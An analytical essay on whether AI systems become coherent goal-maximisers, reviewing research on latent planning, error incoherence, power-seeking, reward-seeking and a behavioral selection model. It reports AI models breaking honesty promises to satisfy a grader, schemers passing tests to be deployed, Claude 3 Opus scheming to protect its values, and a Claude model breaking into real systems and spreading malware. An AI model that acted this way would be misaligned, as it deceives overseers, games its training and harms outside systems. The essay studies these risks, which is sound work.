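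Finding a future word in a network's activity doesn't prove that the network is planning. If a model is counting in twos, a probe can easily predict what the model will write later, but the model doesn't need a plan to keep counting. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes places where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from places where changing the activity changes the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also require the planned word to influence the words before it, so that those words lead up to it. They call this backward planning.

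Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" rather than "a", the model has to predict the noun that follows. They tested five openly available Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest two always chose "a", and only the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Features for words like "accountant" were active before the article, and when the researchers strengthened them, models that had got the article wrong became much more likely to choose "an".

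The same models did much less planning when they wrote couplets. The largest found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a different rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had. A model typically wrote most of the line with little planning, then looked back near the end for the sound it had to match. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

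The Qwen models are small by current standards, and planning improved with size, so we should expect more of it in the largest models. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard for a network to learn, and that models learn it only after running out of simpler ways to reduce their loss. This is close to DragonGod's view that choosing actions by explicit planning takes a lot of computation. But Hanna and Ameisen also point out that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the text supplies the correct next word even after the model makes a bad choice. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may increase the pressure to plan. If so, the shift towards reasoning models may make DragonGod's description less accurate over time.

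Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models used different mechanisms for different tasks. They call the result "piecemeal planning abilities", meaning that a model learns to plan where planning reduces the loss most. A model may plan ahead to write "an accountant" but not to write a rhyme. This is very similar to what DragonGod meant by partial optimisation.

### Do the plans add up to one goal?

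A system could have hundreds of these abilities without any single goal that they all serve, or it could use them all for one lasting goal, as a total optimiser would. We can't tell which from the experiments above, because each covers only one kind of task.

Hägele and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, approached the question through the mistakes that models make. If a capable model consistently pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should all point the same way. If it is what they call a "hot mess", its mistakes should be scattered. They therefore ran each model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

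error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Both have a total error of 9. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version based on probabilities.

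They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models think longer about harder questions. But when the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question, the long attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

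However, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also helped, because random mistakes partly cancel out. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets may work similarly, by giving models more opportunity to backtrack and correct themselves. They add that averaging is often impossible for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

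Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though the trend there was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser stepping towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

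*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the paper's measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never makes mistakes would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger in most of the experiments, and that none of the experiments justifies conclusions about superintelligent AI.

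The researchers accepted part of the critique. In the comments, one said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that the study hadn't measured other kinds of coherence that matter for safety. Another apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written hastily and has since revised, but defended the paper, arguing that the effect of task length is extremely robust and that in two of the three main comparisons, more intelligent systems made less coherent errors.

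The critique seems right about size. One of those two comparisons is the experiment with small imitation networks, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The comparison that used real language models gave mixed results. The finding about length is much better supported, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that even sound experiments of this kind can fail to settle whether the paper's conclusion is right, if the results also fit an explanation that doesn't depend on the models.

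Error-incoherence also can't show whether a system is a total optimiser, which is what matters for DragonGod's argument. If a chess player cared only about winning but sometimes blundered at random, the player's mistakes would be almost entirely variance, yet every move would serve the same goal. A table that lists a fixed reply to every position would have no variance and no goal. To find out whether a model is a total optimiser, researchers would need to give it many unrelated tasks and see whether its choices keep favouring the same outcome, even when that makes it worse at the task. Hägele and colleagues instead measured how much a model's results vary when it repeats one task.

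## What does the argument change in the case for AI risk?

DragonGod's post bears on a well-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In outline, the argument is:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will choose all its actions to achieve some fixed goal as fully as it can.
2. Whatever the goal is, the AI will almost always achieve more of it by gaining power, staying in operation and stopping people from changing the goal.
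3. Developers don't know how to give an AI exactly the goal they want, so its goal will be at least slightly wrong.
4. The AI will therefore take power from humans and resist correction, with catastrophic results.

Instrumental convergence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a small error in the final goal matters, because a maximiser will give up any amount of something the goal leaves out to get slightly more of what it includes.

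DragonGod disputes the first step. Without that step, power might be useful to an AI that never seeks it. Most people could achieve more of their aims if they were richer, but few organise their lives around money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many arguments conclude that AI systems will seek power because it is useful, by assuming that these systems optimise for goals, often as expected utility maximisers.

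The case for AI risk may not need a strict maximiser, though. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that even systems far from optimal can tend to seek power if they are retargetable. This roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward used in training, can redirect the system towards different outcomes. Suppose a robot can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and nine if it stays on. If training could direct it to any of the ten equally easily, nine of the ten targets would require it to stay on.

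This is a serious objection to tying the danger to expected utility maximisers, but it concerns the range of targets a system could have, and developers don't choose targets at random. Opportunity also matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what AI agents do if they have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

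### Predicting from what training selected

To predict how an AI will behave in situations unlike its training, DragonGod advises looking at the behaviour and ways of thinking that training selected, rather than assuming that the system will do whatever scores highest on the selection metric. A footnote applies this to reinforcement learning. A system trained on reward might get the highest possible score by seizing control of its reward signal, but training doesn't necessarily give it that goal.

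Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains the reasoning in more detail. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. It also has a reason not to press it, because doing so could turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves the trash on the floor.

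Training selects for reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner therefore thinks we can't infer from selection alone that the system will want reward itself. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it.

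Turner later added that the essay concerns only one family of training methods, in which the system doesn't use a model of its environment to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on LessWrong, records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner had also noticed the complication that if a system trains on both mazes and sonnets, thinking about reward could help with everything, while skills for mazes help only with mazes.

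This complication now looks important. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

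| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader mattered far more late in training than early on. Its tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, also rose during the run, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many training environments, a possibility Turner had noticed.

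These models weren't seizing their reward signal, so the footnote still holds. DragonGod's advice also holds in a sense, because training had selected for attention to the grader. But someone who assumed that a trained system simply keeps its old habits would have predicted the late version's behaviour badly. To use the advice, we need to know which of many possible motives training selected, and we often can't tell from good behaviour in training.

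### Is a single fixed goal unnatural?

Earlier in 2023, DragonGod had made a broader case against the first step, while calling it low-confidence speculation. In DragonGod's terms, a system has strong coherence if its decisions are well described as an attempt to maximise one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod suspected that strong coherence is "anti-natural", meaning that intelligent systems in the real world don't tend to have it.

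*Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* gives the argument two premises. The first is that learning produces values that depend on context. A person might be thrifty in the supermarket and generous at a friend's wedding, without trading thrift off against generosity at any fixed rate. DragonGod took this idea from shard theory, an account of learned values developed by Turner and Quintin Pope, and extended it from reinforcement learning to selection processes in general. The premise fits animals fairly well. Fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors reproduce, but people and other mammals seem to value them for their own sake.

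The second premise is that a system with such values won't turn itself into a maximiser. DragonGod imagines a pill that turns whoever takes it into an expected utility maximiser, and would "most emphatically" refuse it because it would destroy most of what DragonGod values. If both premises hold, more training and more intelligence won't lead to strong coherence.

One commenter replied that if some parts of a mind work together towards a result while others get in each other's way, the cooperating parts should achieve more and gradually take over. DragonGod objected that the strength of each value changes with the situation, so even the cooperating parts wouldn't add up to one fixed utility function. The commenter answered that a mind with context-dependent values might still be flexible enough to develop a coherent goal. The commenter thought humans do this better than other animals because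 their conscious thought has more power over particular desires, but admitted that this wasn't a precise empirical argument.

The same commenter had a better reply to the pill argument. DragonGod was willing to take pills that changed particular desires, including a desire that interfered with values DragonGod endorsed more. The commenter pointed out that this seemed to make DragonGod more coherent, and asked where a long series of such changes would lead. Someone who refused to become a maximiser in one step might still get much closer through many small changes that each seemed sensible at the time. The pill argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a mind would suddenly become a maximiser, but less reason to doubt that it would drift in that direction.

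Chris Leong, another LessWrong user, expected defenders of the traditional view to argue that an AI might begin with rules of thumb from training but replace them with real-time optimisation as it improved itself. After talking to DragonGod, Leong conceded that rules of thumb would handle most decisions but still expected explicit thought about novel ones, which seems reasonable. But self-improvement could also turn searches into habits, as Leela's training did, because habits take less computation.

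Another objection, from Vladimir Nesov, is that systems with changeable values might build a maximiser even if they never turn themselves into one. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a highly capable system directly. People can only produce one by a process such as training, and DragonGod had argued that such processes don't produce maximisers. Nesov thought people might learn to design highly capable systems directly within five years, and AI systems perhaps sooner. Anyone can also put a capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal. Nesov called this a somewhat inefficient algorithm and a very bad idea for most goals, but thought enough determination would make it more efficient.

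DragonGod's argument doesn't fully address Nesov's objection, because it is about what selection tends to produce and Nesov is describing deliberate construction. But even if Nesov is right, the first very capable systems could be the messy kind that DragonGod expects. The danger would then depend partly on whether those systems, or the people using them, go on to build something more single-minded.

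### Would training favour dangerous motives?

In the February 2023 post *Incentives and Selection*, DragonGod complained that many arguments show only that an AI could do something terrible, not that it would benefit from doing so or that ordinary training favours systems that would do it.

Sudden human extinction was one of the examples. DragonGod expected an AI to find it cheaper to buy more than 99% of valuable goods and services than to produce them itself, so the collapse of civilisation would leave it much poorer. A commenter replied that an AI with long-term goals would care little about today's economy, since almost everything it could gain lies in the future, and that it might welcome a collapse that stopped people from modifying it or building a rival. DragonGod thought this depended on one AI gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, and didn't expect that to happen. Another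 commenter pointed out that an AI able to destroy humanity could probably find cheaper ways to remove the threat, such as restricting people's access to computers.

The other example was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its real goal. Such a model would have to understand what its developers want, want something else, know that it was in training, and care what happened to its goal afterwards. DragonGod couldn't see why training would select for this unusual combination. Humans offer no precedent, because they didn't understand what evolution selects for until long after leaving the environment that shaped them. DragonGod also thought that deceptive alignment requires strong coherence, since the model has to protect one goal from every attempt to change it.

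Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, provide much of the analysis that DragonGod had asked for. They ask which motives would lead an AI to act in ways that cause training to strengthen those same motives. Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing tests, and some of the tests are wrong. A model that only wants to write correct code will fail the wrong tests and lose reward. Three other kinds of model could pass them all:

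- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as power or paperclips, and passes the tests so that developers will deploy it.
- A "kludge" has a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing whoever reads the code, which together earn full reward.

The kludge is closest to DragonGod's picture of a learned mind, but Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that a learned mind's motives will be very piecemeal. When training introduces a new kind of task, a narrow motive may not apply, while a general one such as seeking reward still does, so training strengthens the general one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal and doesn't require reasoning about further ends. But narrow motives are quicker to act on, and developers may use so few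 kinds of reward that one narrow motive for each is enough.

Under the model, selection could also favour deception. Before release, developers might test an AI by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself. A schemer that recognised the test would refuse, because it wants to be deployed. If developers keep rejecting the AIs that accept, they may end up choosing schemers, unless they have other ways to detect them.

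A schemer also doesn't need to have one goal for every situation. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, schemed to protect its values about animal welfare in some contexts and about avoiding harm in others. It may have held both values throughout, but the example is a reason to doubt that deception requires strong coherence in DragonGod's sense.

None of this shows that dangerous motives are likely. Many current models finish training without discovering cheats that would have earned them more reward, so selection is far from complete. Mallen and Shlegeris also say that competition doesn't require developers to build generally coherent AIs, the kind in the most worrying traditional stories of AI takeover. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out an AI's reflection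 on its own values, which might be the main influence on them. DragonGod's critics expected AIs to become coherent through this kind of reflection.

### Is partial optimisation dangerous enough?

In a 2024 comment, Millidge agreed with Turner that common forms of reinforcement learning don't produce systems that reason explicitly about maximising reward. But Millidge expected AI to develop towards systems like AlphaGo, which combine direct and amortised optimisation, and thought most of the danger would come from them. Turner replied that direct optimisation hadn't worked at scale. Reasoning models have since come somewhat closer to what Millidge expected, though they search mostly by writing out their thoughts rather than by using a search program that engineers added.

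Such a system can do harm without any goal beyond its current task. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Along the way, the model tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account.

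That is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The model sought resources because its task called for them, without needing a lifelong goal. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, but it found no attempt to hide their actions and no goals beyond the exercises. In a simulation of the worst case, newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

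The incidents show that partial optimisation can be dangerous, but they don't show that it leads to permanent loss of human control. In at least one of the four, the model stopped when it identified its surroundings as real, which a determined maximiser would have had no reason to do. The size of the task probably matters more than whether the goal is permanent. If a company told an AI to run its business for ten years, the AI would have most of the same reasons to gather resources and avoid interference as a system with a permanent goal of making profit.

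### DragonGod's later views

DragonGod didn't conclude that AI is safe. Another of DragonGod's notes from 2023 said that most of the catastrophic risk still lay in superhuman agentic systems, which act on their own and do it better than people. The leading models of the time weren't superhuman agents. DragonGod worried that campaigners who seemed to call the next models a threat to humanity's existence would lose credibility when nothing happened.

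By October 2026, DragonGod considered AI superhuman at programming and mathematics, but still thought that humanity could withstand a takeover attempt by the AI systems of that time. DragonGod now expects dangerous AI to take the form of "AI civilisations", in which many models specialise, trade and cooperate. Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a different scenario, in which the first self-improving AI gets so far ahead of its rivals that it alone decides the future.

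A commenter asked how a civilisation of AIs could be stable, since one of them might eventually learn to redesign itself and leave the others behind. DragonGod granted that the AIs might merge into a single agent as they became more capable, but thought an economy of separate AIs was more likely to last. Such an economy benefits from specialisation and trade, and smarter models could start new firms within it. DragonGod thinks humans could lose control of this economy before any single AI was powerful enough to take over. In the February 2023 post, DragonGod had already suggested that extinction would come slowly, as the economy became less hospitable to humans.
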